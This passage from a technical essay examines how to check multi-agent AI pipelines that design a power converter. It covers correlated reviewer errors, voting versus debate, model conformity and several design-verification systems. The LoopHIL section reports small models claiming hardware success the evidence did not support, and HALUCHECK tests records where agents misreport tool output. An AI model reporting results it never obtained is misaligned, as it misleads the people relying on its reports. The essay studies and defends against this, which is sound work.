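$$P(\text{survival}) = \prod_{k=1}^{n-1} s_k = 0.246 \times 0.483 \times 0.893 \approx 10.6\%$$

Here *n* is the number of agents and *s<sub>k</sub>* is the share of errors that escape check *k*. The formula would hold if each check had an independent chance of catching each error, but the results show that the checks were not independent. All three together caught 76.9% of errors, barely more than the first one alone. The first check missed 85 errors. The other two caught only 5 of these, whereas independent checks would have caught about 48.

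The checks all made the same comparison, so they tended to fail on the same figures. Singh and Pawar attribute some of the misses to rounding, unit conversion and changes of format, such as "$71.2 billion" becoming "71.2B". The formula requires the second check's escape rate among errors that escaped the first. Calculated this way, the share of errors that escape every check is 23.1%. The measured survival rate is lower, at 16.2%, probably because later agents left out some of the figures the checks had missed.

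The 10.7% for the third check also understates what it can do. Only 24.6% of the altered figures were still in the text when it ran, so it caught over 40% of those. Singh and Pawar also planted every error after the first agent, so the later checks had no new errors to find. In a real pipeline, every agent adds its own mistakes. For example, the claim that the converter meets an emissions standard first appears in the documentation, so a check on the requirements or the calculations could not catch it.

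The experiment therefore gives less reason to favour the first handover than Singh and Pawar suggest. It does support checking each kind of claim soon after the step that produces it, while a single comparison can still test it, and correcting any errors found.

### Three reviewers with the same blind spot

A reviewer agent can be used to check the many claims that have no reference value a program could look up. Singh and Pawar's pipeline had a reviewer, but it worked without the original filings and made little difference. In the unchecked run, the text contained 65.9% of the altered figures before review and 60.7% afterwards.

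A pipeline can also use several reviewers, which can vote on a claim or *debate* it by reading one another's answers and revising their own over several rounds. Extra reviewers help only to the extent that they make different mistakes. Errors are *correlated* when different models or agents tend to make them on the same items. If the correlation is 1, reviewers miss exactly the same claims, and if it is 0, one reviewer missing a claim makes another no more or less likely to miss it.

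Suppose three reviewers each miss 20% of wrong claims. If their errors are independent, all three miss a claim 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of the time. For correlated errors, a common approach is the beta-binomial model, in which some claims are hard for every reviewer and others are easy for all of them. With a correlation of 0.5, a claim that the first reviewer has missed gets past the second 60% of the time, and a claim that both have missed gets past the third 73% of the time:

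$$0.2 \times 0.6 \times 0.73 \approx 8.8\%$$

So eleven times as many wrong claims get past all three reviewers.

The reviewing agents may well all miss the problem with the emissions claim. Product documents often contain such a sentence, and in published documents it is usually true, so models trained on similar text may fail to flag it. Three approvals would then be little better evidence than one. A single reviewer that has been told nobody has built the board yet has much better grounds for rejecting the claim, whatever model it runs on.

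The rule for combining verdicts also matters. At a correlation of 0.5, the three reviewers miss 18.4% of wrong claims if it takes two objections to stop a claim, hardly better than one reviewer's 20%. They miss 8.8% if one objection is enough, but the pipeline then has to deal with every reviewer's false alarms. Requiring only one objection seems worth the extra false alarms when a mistake would mean making a new board, provided that an objection triggers a lookup or a calculation and doesn't simply delete the claim.

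### How correlated the errors are

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers to classify pairs of sentences, for example by whether the second followed from the first. The reference answers were the majority view of 100 people. On the main dataset, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. A standard formula from survey sampling converts this into an equivalent number of independent votes:

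$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,\bar{\phi}} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.39} \approx 2.2$$

where *k* is the number of judges and φ̄ is the average correlation. At this correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.6 votes. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges. The panel beat its best member by 0.2 points on one dataset and lost to it by 6.5 and 2.5 points on two others.

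People disagree about many of these sentence pairs, so some of the shared "errors" may be defensible readings. But when Kohli looked only at pairs on which at least 80% of the people agreed, the nine models were still worth just 2.7 votes. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46.

Questions with firmer answers show a similar pattern. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, a 2026 benchmark, tested 15 models on the Colombian legal system. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model chose the correct answer. A majority vote got only 84.3% right, while the best single model got 90.5%. Models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Citing a clause in a safety standard is a similar task, and a majority of reviewers could easily outvote the only one that has the clause right.

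Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 failed on 5.2% of the problems in one mathematics benchmark, and no method that picks one of the models' answers can get those problems right. The correlations between pairs of models implied a figure of only about 2%, so a calculation based on pairs, like the one for the three reviewers, can be too optimistic for a large panel. The 5.2% comes from only 17 problems, and an error in the answer key would also make every model appear to fail. Still, Chen found that combining models rarely beat using the best one.

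Better models may not solve the problem of shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated among more accurate models and among models from the same developer. People seem to differ from one another more than models do. According to *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), three models' forecasting errors had an average correlation of 0.77, while correlations among human forecasters are typically between 0.1 and 0.3.

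### A different model or a better one

A common response is to take the reviewer from another developer. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, examined how much this helps. If two reviewers wrongly accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the chance that both accept the same false claim is

$$P(\text{both wrong}) = p_1 p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

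The first term is what independent reviewers would produce, and the second is the extra overlap. If two reviewers each accept 20% of false claims and the correlation is 0.36, both accept 9.8% of false claims. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but choosing a second reviewer that accepts only 10% of false claims reduces it to 6.3%.

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models and found an average correlation of 0.36 within model families and 0.26 across them. Pairs from different families agreed on 8.9% of false claims, compared with 9.8% for pairs from the same family. A second method of measurement reversed the order, with 8.9% for different families and 8.4% for the same family. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so the choice of models mattered far more than whether they came from different families.

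These figures come from probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, and the models had their reasoning switched off. The two models also judged fixed claims, whereas a reviewer in a pipeline judges another agent's work. The figures therefore don't account for models' tendency to prefer their own text, which Gorbett and colleagues note from earlier research and which is one reason to use a different model as the reviewer.

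The same study describes a test that needs no answer key and little extra compute. The pipeline asks each reviewer about a claim and, in a separate call, about its opposite. For the converter, the two claims could be that the ripple current stays within 0.6 A at a 36 V input and that it exceeds 0.6 A. A reviewer that accepts both must be wrong about one of them. After an adjustment for the models' tendency to answer yes, this test exposed 30% to 78% of the errors that two models shared in their written answers. Most of the remaining errors were consistent, meaning that at least one model accepted the false claim and rejected the true one. A reviewer working from the wrong input voltage would make this kind of error.

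### Voting, debate and pressure to agree

Voting works well against random slips. In *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025), a single agent running the small model Qwen2.5-7B got 81% of arithmetic questions right, and a vote among five such agents got 99%. Meyerson and colleagues relied on the same effect to solve their million-step puzzle. If an agent occasionally misplaces a decimal point in the inductor calculation, running it several times should help. But voting won't catch a wrong input voltage in the handover, because every run will use the listed 24 V and vote for 33 µH.

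Agents scored lower on average when they debated than when they voted. Over seven benchmarks, the Qwen averages were 72.1% for a single agent, 76.9% for voting and 73.8% for the best form of debate. With Llama 3.1-8B, the averages were 62.0%, 72.4% and 69.9%, in the same order. On the arithmetic questions, one form of debate lowered the Qwen agents' score to 76% after two rounds and 67% after five.

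Choi and colleagues explain this with a model of how agents change their minds. Each agent has some degree of belief in every possible answer and moves towards the answers that its peers give. Right and wrong answers influence it in proportion to how common they already are, so on average its belief in the right answer doesn't change. The argument depends on right answers being no more persuasive than wrong ones, which is plausible when agents exchange only opinions but less so when one of them can quote the line of a datasheet that settles the matter.

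Other theories are more favorable to debate. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) cites, alongside this result, a proof by Hu and colleagues that debate can outperform the initial majority vote under certain conditions. *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026) explains the success or failure of discussion by a single agent's accuracy and how often agents withhold disagreement. When agents rarely withhold it, a discussion can recover the right answer even if most of the group starts out wrong.

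However, models often give in when their peers disagree with them. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) tested 23 open-weight models by having them answer alone, then telling them that several peers all agreed on a different answer. When the peers were wrong, the models abandoned their correct answers on 22.8% of multiple-choice questions and 71.0% of open-ended questions that required them to recall a fact. Supplying a part's voltage limit from memory is closer to the second task. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) reports, from a review of earlier work, that models are easier to mislead than to correct.

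Larger models seem less swayed by their peers. In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), models with at least 27 billion parameters went along with seven wrong peers 7.1% of the time, compared with 27.8% for models with 4 billion or fewer. The large models conformed less with each peer that gave the right answer instead, while the small ones hardly changed until the wrong answer was close to losing its majority. The leading models are presumably much larger still, so they may resist better, but a pipeline can avoid most of the problem by collecting each reviewer's verdict before showing it the others'.

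### A deployed reviewer for circuit schematics

Hardware companies already use a multi-agent reviewer called DRCY, made by the American company AllSpice. It compares the connections in a schematic with the manufacturers' datasheets. Conventional design software can confirm that a chip's reset pin connects to something, but doesn't check whether the datasheet calls for that connection.

*DRCY* (Dumont, Herbert and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one agent sorts the components on each page into functional groups, such as a voltage regulator with its resistors and capacitors. Other agents find the datasheets, pick out the relevant pages and extract the pin functions and voltage limits. A critic agent scores each extraction out of ten, and if the score is too low, the system tries another source, up to five attempts in total. Several copies of a review agent then examine each group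 in parallel, and a consensus agent combines their findings.

The consensus agent gives more weight to problems that several copies found. If only one copy reports a problem, the agent checks it against the schematic and the datasheets before deciding whether to keep it. A majority vote would discard an error that only one reviewer had noticed.

AllSpice's *Using AI in schematic design reviews* (2026) describes an error similar to the inductor error. A schematic labelled a regulator's output 1.8 V, but the two resistors that set it gave a different voltage. DRCY took the regulator's reference voltage from the datasheet, calculated the real output and suggested another resistor value. It could catch the error because the label stated the voltage the designer wanted. A reviewer can also catch the inductor error if it is told that the ripple limit applies up to 36 V.

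Dumont and colleagues give no accuracy figures. The best available numbers come from a customer trial that AllSpice describes in *How hardware engineering teams evaluate DRCY* (2026). Over two weeks, a defence electronics manufacturer ran DRCY on real designs and on schematics with deliberate errors. DRCY flagged 26 issues, including four genuine ones that had already passed human review. AllSpice says DRCY found all the deliberate errors but does not say how many there were. An engineer quoted on the same page says it caught "a lot of" the errors in the first schematic they uploaded, which sounds like fewer than all.

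DRCY usefully found four errors that trained reviewers had overlooked, any of which might have required a new board. But AllSpice doesn't say how many of the other 22 issues were deliberate errors, problems the engineers already knew about, or false alarms, so the trial's false-alarm rate is unknown. DRCY sometimes flagged parts that the engineers had left out on purpose in one version of a product. It also misread some datasheets and retrieved the wrong variant of others.

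A wrong datasheet causes correlated errors because every copy of the review agent, as well as the consensus agent, receives the same extracted specifications. Running more copies would only make the wrong finding look more certain. AllSpice responded by building its own datasheet service, which addresses the source of the error. Its product documentation, *drcy ai design review*, still warns that DRCY can raise false alarms and miss problems, and that an engineer should confirm its findings.

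### How well models detect planted errors

Claims about reviewer agents depend heavily on what researchers measure. In *Hallucination Mitigation Using Agentic AI Natural Language-Based Frameworks*, Gosmar and Dahl (2026) sent 310 questions about invented places and people to a GPT-3.5 agent told never to add a disclaimer. Two GPT-4o reviewers, told to add disclaimers, then rewrote each answer. The hallucination score improved for 302 of the 310 questions, but the score measures wording, not whether the claims are true.

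Disclaimers do have some value. A worse problem for engineering use is that the score counts references to real-world evidence as a sign of hallucination. That makes sense when the subject is an invented kingdom, but a design document would score worse for citing its datasheets. Gosmar and Dahl revised the paper in November 2026 to correct a sign error in the score. They also dropped the percentage improvements they had reported earlier, including one of 2,737%, because the starting score was close to zero.

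*From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces HALUCHECK, a benchmark that tests detection more directly. The researchers changed names, numbers or details in accurate passages. They also altered records of agents at work, for instance so that an agent misreports what a tool returned. A model has to say whether each text or record contains a hallucination. An answer of "uncertain" earns half a point, so guessing and always answering "uncertain" both score about 50%. The table shows four of the 14 models.

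| Model | Errors in English text | Locating the error (F1) | Agent records, English | Agent records, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 73.0% | 72.3% | 64.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 71.3% | 42.9% | 72.4% | 50.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 72.1% | 47.0% | 65.8% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 61.8% | 28.3% | 70.3% | 50.5% |

Most of the 14 models were much worse at locating an error than at detecting that a passage contained one. A reviewer that can't identify the wrong value isn't much help to the agent that has to fix it. Current models such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are not among the 14 and may well do better.

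The results for agent records are more surprising, because the record itself often contains the evidence of an error. If a parts agent reads a limit of 34 V in a datasheet and reports 40 V, a reviewer can notice the discrepancy without outside knowledge. Yet the best score in English was 72%. Qiu and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the length of the records and the number of steps a model has to follow. A reviewer that has the evidence may therefore still miss the error if the record is long.

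HALUCHECK also includes descriptions of entities that don't exist, the closest match to the converter's invented transistor. In English, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered "uncertain" for 93% of them and GPT-5.4 for 92%. Judging by the scores, neither model accepted any of the 500 as real. A similar reviewer would probably doubt the invented part number too, but it might doubt a real transistor released last month just as much, so its doubts should prompt a catalogue search. In tests with five smaller Qwen models, web search generally improved detection more than extra reasoning did.

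### Setting up the checks

In the converter pipeline, the first check belongs right after the requirements agent and the second right after the calculation. A program should do the checks it can, such as looking up a part number or recalculating the ripple at both ends of the input range. When a check finds an error, the pipeline has to correct it and then rerun every step that used the wrong value. Changing the inductor to 44 µH brings the ripple current at 36 V back to 0.6 A, so the 5 µF capacitor is suitable after all. If a later agent had already enlarged the capacitor to compensate, the capacitor would now be bigger than necessary.

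The reviewer should run on a different model from the agent whose work it checks, but its accuracy matters more than this difference. A weak model from another developer may share fewer errors with the original agent and still miss more of that agent's mistakes. The simplest way to choose a reviewer is to plant errors in old designs, try several models on them, and count the errors each model misses and the correct claims it rejects. If two models do about equally well, the better choice is the one whose misses overlap less with the original agent's.

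The reviewer's inputs probably matter more than its underlying model. If it gets only the calculating agent's output, it will approve 33 µH. The consistency checks in Geng and colleagues' pipeline had a similar limitation. The reviewer should also get the original brief, which shows that the input goes up to 36 V, and the relevant page of the datasheet instead of a summary by the agent under review. It should be asked a narrow question, such as whether this chip tolerates 36 V. Where possible, it should work out its own answer before it receives the first agent's, since a confident wrong answer can sway it.

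A reviewer with the brief can also flag the 3 A peak load, but only the user can settle whether it is real.

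## Checking claims against parts data, calculation and simulation

Outside evidence can expose four of the five errors planted in the converter, but one of these, the emissions claim, can't be checked until a board exists. For the other three, the pipeline can look up each part, extract its ratings, compare them with what the circuit requires, recalculate the component values and simulate the result.

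### Five checks on the converter

The pipeline first searches a distributor's catalogue for every part number on the list. The search for the invented transistor returns nothing. Only exact matches should count, because an ordinary search may return a similar part, which an agent could take as confirmation that the listed part exists. An empty result from one distributor doesn't prove that a part is invented, so the program should check the manufacturer's catalogue before rejecting it.

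An agent then opens the datasheet of each real part and extracts the ratings that the design depends on. For the controller, it should return the maximum input voltage with its unit, the page number and the table row or sentence that states it. A simple program can confirm that the quoted text is in the document. This stops the agent from supplying a limit from memory, but not from picking the wrong row. Datasheets commonly list both an absolute maximum, beyond which the part may fail, and a lower recommended maximum, and a quotation of either would pass this check.

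Next, a program compares the ratings with the circuit's requirements. Su and colleagues require a voltage rating of at least 1.2 times the peak voltage across the part. With a 36 V input, the rating must be at least 43.2 V. The planted controller fails this test, and so would one rated for 40 V.

To recalculate the inductor, the program should take its inputs from the user's brief instead of the calculating agent's output, and put the highest input voltage into the sizing formula:

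$$L = \frac{12 \times (36 - 12)}{0.6 \times 300{,}000 \times 36} \approx 44\ \text{µH}$$

The planted 33 µH inductor is too small, but whether the program rejects it depends on how far a part may differ from the calculated value. Some tolerance is necessary because manufacturers sell inductors in standard values. Su and colleagues accept inductors within 25% of the calculated value, which for this converter would allow 33.3 to 55.6 µH. The 33 µH inductor would only just fail, and a 39 µH inductor would pass although its ripple current reaches 0.68 A. Any inductor below the calculated value breaks the ripple limit, so the tolerance here should extend only upwards.

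Finally, the pipeline simulates the circuit. SPICE, the standard family of circuit simulators, takes a list of components and connections and computes the voltages and currents over time. At 24 V, the undersized inductor gives 0.6 A of ripple and passes. At 36 V, it gives 0.8 A and fails only if the pipeline tests ripple current.

| Planted error | Check that should catch it | Checks it can pass |
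|---|---|---|
| Invented transistor | Catalogue lookup | Recalculation, simulation |
| Controller outside its ratings | Comparison with the datasheet | Catalogue lookup, recalculation, simulation |
| 33 µH inductor | Recalculation or simulation at 36 V | Catalogue lookup, comparison of voltage ratings |
| Emissions claim | None of the five | All five |
| 3 A peak load | None of the five | All five |

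A simulation can miss the invented transistor because it often uses a generic transistor model, which works just as well for a part that nobody makes. It can miss the controller because many simulations leave it out and supply its switching signals directly.

### Su and colleagues' workflow

Su and colleagues built a six-stage workflow around such checks. It turns the request into a specification, chooses a circuit and calculates its values, selects real parts, simulates the power circuit, adds the controller and its supporting parts, and produces the schematic, parts list and reports. At the end, it exports the connections from the finished schematic and compares them with its own record of the design.

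One feedback loop covers part selection. Each position in the circuit has a "contract", a list of the value, ratings and other properties that a part must have. The workflow searches its own catalogue, the distributor Mouser's live data and manufacturers' datasheets. If no candidate fits, it widens the search or fetches missing datasheets. If no real part could fit, it changes the circuit.

The other loop surrounds the simulation. If the output voltage or its ripple misses the target, the workflow resizes the inductor or capacitor. If a part comes under more stress than expected, the workflow tightens that part's contract and selects again. When it runs out of attempts, it delivers its best design and a list of unresolved items. The default version makes only one round of new selections after the simulation.

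The language model, Qwen3.5-Plus, has a small role. By default, ordinary code reads the request, calculates the values and matches parts to contracts. The model interprets datasheet text that is too irregular for code, and the workflow accepts its interpretation only after checking it against the source document. The results are therefore mainly evidence about outside checks rather than teams of agents.

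In one case study, the workflow designed an 80 kHz converter with the same voltages and load as the running example. It calculated an inductance of 167 µH, which matches the formula for a 36 V input and 0.6 A of ripple, and selected a 180 µH part. The design had 29 component positions. Simulations at 24 V and 36 V, and at half load, gave an average output between 11.8 and 11.9 V.

The other case study was a dual active bridge, a more complicated converter whose transformer isolates the output from the input. It had 87 component positions and had to convert 48 V to 24 V. The simulated output was 22.7 V, about 5% low but within the 10% tolerance that Su and colleagues set.

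For comparison, they gave both tasks to the same language model in a single prompt without tools.

| Measure | Model alone | Full workflow |
|---|---|---|
| Component positions with a verified part | 4 of 18 (22.2%) | 70 of 71 (98.6%) |
| Different part numbers verified | 3 of 14 (21.4%) | 17 of 17 (100%) |
| Part's actual value matches the design | 0 of 7 (0%) | 43 of 44 (97.7%) |
| Circuit runs in the simulator and meets its targets | 0 of 2 (0%) | 2 of 2 (100%) |

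The workflow left only one component unverified, the inductor in the simpler converter. It marked the inductor "UNKNOWN" because the available documents didn't fully show how much current the part could carry before losing inductance.

On its own, the model made several of the errors planted in the running example. It wrote placeholder names where the dual active bridge needed a real transformer and inductor. It put capacitors rated for 10 V across the 36 V input and the 12 V output. For a 10 milliohm resistor, it gave the part number of a 10 ohm resistor, which is a thousand times too large.

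It also chose a TPS54331 as the controller, calling it an 80 kHz timing reference for an external transistor. According to the Texas Instruments documentation that Su and colleagues cite, this chip accepts an input of at most 28 V, switches at a fixed 570 kHz and contains its own transistor. The chip would pass a catalogue lookup, but comparing its 28 V limit with the 36 V in the request is enough to reject it.

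These are large differences, but the model alone had one attempt and no catalogue, datasheets, calculator or simulator. The comparison shows that the full workflow did better than the model alone on two tasks, but not which part of the workflow mattered most or whether one agent with the same tools would have done as well. Su and colleagues list a baseline with tools as future work. They also ran the workflow with what they call a warm library, presumably one that already held data on suitable parts. No user confirmed anything between the request and the finished design, so the results provide no evidence about user confirmation.

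### Part data and precise feedback

Ablations of another system give a better idea of which evidence matters. In *PCBSchemaGen* (Zou, Han and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes code that describes a circuit schematic. Ordinary software, called a *verifier*, checks the schematic in five layers, from basic electrical faults to special rules for power circuits. It returns any errors to the model, which gets four attempts in total.

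Before writing, the model receives entries from a *knowledge graph*, a structured collection of facts about components. Each chip's entry states every pin's role, such as power supply or feedback, and lists rules, such as which pins must never be connected to each other. Another language model extracts these facts from datasheets.

The table shows how often Gemma-4-31B, a fairly small open-weight model, produced a schematic that passed the verifier in 15 runs of each of 62 tasks.

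| Version | All tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 81.3% | 47.1% |
| Knowledge graph without pin roles | 77.6% | 36.1% |
| No knowledge graph | 26.8% | 2.0% |
| Feedback gives only the type of error | 60.4% | 13.3% |
| Feedback says only pass or fail | 57.7% | 11.8% |
| Four separate attempts without feedback | 60.5% | 6.7% |

Removing the knowledge graph hurt results the most. This is unsurprising, because a model without information on what each pin does is unlikely to wire a chip correctly. The ablation used only Gemma, and a stronger model might have learned more pin layouts in training and be less affected.

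Surprisingly, telling the model that it had failed, or even what type of error it had made, was no better overall than letting it start afresh four times. Feedback helped when it identified the faulty pin. In one run, a voltage regulator's enable pin, which needs a voltage for the chip to start, had no connection to a supply. The verifier identified the chip and the pin, and the model fixed the fault by connecting the pin to the input supply through a resistor.

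For the converter, a failed check should return a message the agent can act on, such as "ripple current 0.8 A at 36 V, limit 0.6 A, inductor too small". A message like "calculation failed" leaves the agent to guess which of several numbers is wrong.

Zou and colleagues also compared graded scores with a simple pass or fail. The verifier normally gives each schematic a score between 0 and 1, which the system uses to decide which earlier attempt to revise. On a subset of 20 tasks, the pass rate was 78.0% with graded scores and 72.7% with pass or fail. The rule for choosing between attempts mattered less. Always revising the attempt with the best record lowered the pass rate by only 2.9 points on the full set.

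None of these gains came from adding an agent. Zou and colleagues compared PCBSchemaGen with Circuitron, a design tool in which one step plans the circuit and another writes the code. With the same model and number of calls, Circuitron passed 41.9% of the time, about half the rate of the full PCBSchemaGen system. The experiment doesn't quite establish that evidence matters more than the number of agents, because the two systems differ in several ways, and without its knowledge graph PCBSchemaGen did worse than Circuitron. Nobody tested extra agents with the same part data and feedback.

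Still, the results fit Tran and Kiela's argument that agents can't add information by passing on what they already have. So a designer with a weak pipeline should probably give the existing agents better part data before adding another agent.

### Checking from memory and from documents

Joseph compared internal and external checking more directly. In one version of the system, a model drafted an answer, wrote questions about the claims in it and answered them from memory. In another, the model received relevant documents before writing but didn't check its draft. The full version did both, and searched for more documents when its confidence in a claim was low.

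The factual accuracy score was 55.9 when the model checked its draft from memory, 60.8 with documents alone and 71.4 with both. The documents helped more than the self-check, but the model still made mistakes with them, and checking the draft against them removed some of these. Joseph didn't report results with neither documents nor self-checking, so the value of checking from memory alone is unknown. The models were Mistral 7B and LLaMA 2, both several generations old, and even the combination had a precision of only 0.48.

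*pcbGPT* (King, Kehrberg and colleagues, 2026) shows that some errors remain even when documents and checks are both available. Its agent has datasheet summaries and a search tool for the component library of KiCad, a free circuit-design program. Software rejects any component or pin that isn't in the library, so it catches invented parts. It also looks for electrical faults. A validation agent then compares the design with the request and the datasheet summaries.

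Four models attempted 20 tasks five times each. The best, GPT-5.3-Codex, exactly matched a reference design in 90% of its runs. A human grader judged that 115 of the models' 400 designs did not work. In 59% of these, a supporting component, such as a resistor or capacitor that a chip needs around it, was missing, unnecessary or of the wrong type. Parts of the circuit were wrongly connected in 40%, and supporting components had the wrong value in 34%.

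In one task, designing a 12 V to 5 V buck converter, 13 of 20 runs failed, and eight of the failed designs contained a wrong component value. The search tool guarantees that a component exists in the library, but it doesn't check whether a 33 µH inductor is large enough. Some designs in the experiment had the wrong resistors for setting a regulator's output voltage, which a short calculation from the datasheet could have caught.

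King and colleagues didn't run the system without its checks, so nobody knows how many errors the checks removed. They also used the same model for the design and validation agents in each run, and the two agents may well have missed the same errors. Users can inspect and revise designs in the web version of pcbGPT, but the experiment used the automatic version.

### What a passed check establishes

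A less thorough check can make a design look better. When Zou and colleagues kept only the verifier's basic electrical layer, the pass rate rose from 88.1% to 98.3% on easy tasks and from 72.4% to 84.9% on the others. The designs were no better. The pass rates rose because the remaining layer could not detect some of the faults.

An experienced circuit-board designer who didn't know the full verifier's verdicts rejected 10 of 150 designs that it had accepted. The verifier tests only the structure of a circuit, mainly which pins connect to which. It doesn't test how the circuit behaves, how hot it gets or how much radio noise it emits, so the 33 µH inductor would probably pass all five layers if it were connected correctly.

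Simulation tests a design's behaviour only against the targets set for it. In the first of Su and colleagues' case studies, the user allowed 0.6 V of output ripple, and the simulated ripple at 36 V was about 0.07 V. An inductor 25% too small would have raised it by roughly a third, to about 0.09 V, and the design would still have passed easily. If the ripple current matters, the pipeline needs a separate target for it.

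A passed check also applies only to the version tested. In *Agentic Electronic Design Automation*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2026) surveyed 115 systems that use language models in circuit and chip design. They argue that success at one stage doesn't show that the result is usable at the next. An outdated file of timing limits or an incompatible component library can make a correct design fail. The evidence passed to the next stage therefore needs to identify the files, versions and settings it refers to.

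Suppose the converter passes simulation with a 47 µH inductor, and the parts agent then replaces the inductor with a cheaper one of the same nominal value. The new part may lose more of its inductance at high current, so the old result no longer supports the claim that the ripple stays below 0.6 A. The pipeline should record the exact parts, input voltage and load used for each result, and discard the result when any of these change. This matters most when the pipeline checks at every handover, because later agents have more chances to change something that has already passed.

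### When the evidence is wrong

Datasheets are usually reliable, but a model's reading of them is less so. Zou and colleagues had engineers check the extracted data for 482 pins. Before repairs, about 7% of the pin roles and 12% of the rules the model extracted were wrong, and it missed 15% of the rules it should have found. Human repairs raised accuracy to 98% or 99%, so engineers partly built the knowledge graph that improved results so much in the ablation.

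Extraction errors are especially harmful when the designing agent and the check use the same extracted data. If the data lists 60 V for a controller whose datasheet gives 28 V, the agent may choose that controller and the check will approve it. Requiring the supporting passage with each value helps, because a program or a second reader can then check the value against the original document.

Simulation results can also be misleading. Su and colleagues used simplified transistor models and left the controller out of the simulation, so they don't treat passing the simulation as proof that the complete converter is stable or stays cool enough. A detailed model from the manufacturer would help, but an agent would still have to set up the simulation correctly.

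*SPARC* (Sadia, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that answers questions about circuit diagrams by having several agents write and run SPICE simulations. It answered 83% correctly, compared with about 51% for leading models on their own. Handing the mathematics to a simulator produced a large gain, but about one answer in six was still wrong.

A single question may need several simulations. To find out whether the converter's ripple stays within its limit, an agent has to simulate more than one input voltage. A run at 24 V alone would give an accurate result but lead to the wrong conclusion. Simulations can also lack values they need. If neither the diagram nor the question gives a resistance, Sadia and colleagues' system fills in a default so that the simulation can run. The answer then depends on an assumed value, which a design pipeline should label as an assumption.

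### Measurements that nobody made

An agent can also report a result without having run the test. In *LoopHIL*, Shah, Sara and colleagues (2026) asked six models to set up radio links on real equipment in four tasks, ranging from transmitting a plain signal to making a commercial receiver accept packets from a low-power tag. Each model tried every task once with ordinary coding tools and once through LoopHIL, a system that provides measuring instruments, expert notes and automated checks. The equipment was connected in both cases.

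Shah and colleagues then verified each reported success independently, for example by decoding the recorded signal with their own software. The models completed 13 of 24 runs with ordinary tools and 19 of 24 with LoopHIL. On the hardest task, completions rose from one in six to five in six. The experiment tested LoopHIL as a whole, so the gain could have come from the notes or the instruments as much as from the checks.

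With ordinary tools, the two smallest models completed one of their eight runs and claimed success in the other seven, though the hardware evidence didn't support those claims. The larger models failed less often and made no unsupported claims in this condition, but 16 runs are too few to show that they never would.

LoopHIL has two safeguards that a design pipeline could copy. It fixes the specification before testing begins, so an agent can't pass by loosening the target, and it takes its own measurements instead of accepting the agent's figures. For the converter, this means software should start the simulation, save the output file and read the ripple current from it. The documentation agent can then cite the file, but its statement that a simulation passed should not be treated as evidence.

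Even real measurements are limited by the instrument. LoopHIL's decoder tolerates larger timing errors than the commercial receiver, so a link can pass the automated checks and still fail with the receiver it has to work with. Shah and colleagues therefore judged completion separately.

### Claims without a database

The pipeline can look up the emissions standard and the limits the converter would have to meet, but no catalogue lists the emissions of a board that hasn't been built. Until a laboratory report exists for the same version of the board, the documentation should state that the design is untested.

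The 3 A peak load is harder to catch because the other checks make it look well supported. Su and colleagues require inductors and transistors to have a current rating at least 1.25 times the current they carry. If the parts agent takes 3 A as the load, it will look for parts rated for 3.75 A instead of 2.5 A, and those parts will pass every check even though there is no evidence for the 3 A load used to choose them.

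## Choosing what the user confirms, and when

The pipeline has to ask the user about the 3 A peak load. It could ask the user to confirm the rest of the design at the same time, but most of those answers would be of little use, because users often can't tell whether a transistor's part number is real or the inductor formula is right. They can decide what the converter will power and whether a smaller board is worth a higher price.

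Some questions that look technical are about the user's priorities. For example, Su and colleagues' workflow left an inductor unverified. If the user were asked "Is this inductor suitable?", they might just guess. It would be better to tell them that its current limit is undocumented and ask whether they would rather test this part or pay more for one with a complete datasheet. The answer depends on their budget and schedule.

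### A confirmation screen for the converter

After the requirements stage, the pipeline could stop and show the user this table:

| Item | Value | Source | Question for the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input voltage | 24 to 36 V | user's brief | none |
| Output | 12 V at 2 A | user's brief | none |
| Switching frequency | 300 kHz | user's brief | none |
| Ripple current | 0.6 A | user's brief | none |
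| Peak load | 3 A | **assumed** | What will the converter power, and does it ever draw more than 2 A? |
| Output voltage ripple | not specified | none | How steady does the 12 V need to be? |
| Emissions standard | not specified | none | Will you sell the product, and where? |
| Cost or size | not specified | none | Which matters more if we can't have both? |

The 3 A peak is the only number on the screen that didn't come from the brief. The question beside it is about the load rather than whether 3 A is right, because a user with no figure in mind may simply accept the one shown. If the converter will power an LED strip that never draws more than 2 A, the pipeline deletes the peak. If it will power a motor, the pipeline needs the starting current and how long it lasts.

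The screen works only if the source column is accurate, so the program that checks each figure against the brief should also show the user the words it found.

If the pipeline instead finishes the whole design before asking "Approve this design?", the 3 A is one line in a long document, and nothing marks it as a guess. Approving the design also appears to approve the invented transistor and the emissions claim, which the user had no means of checking. If the user rejects the design, the rejection doesn't identify what to change.

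### Questions before drawing

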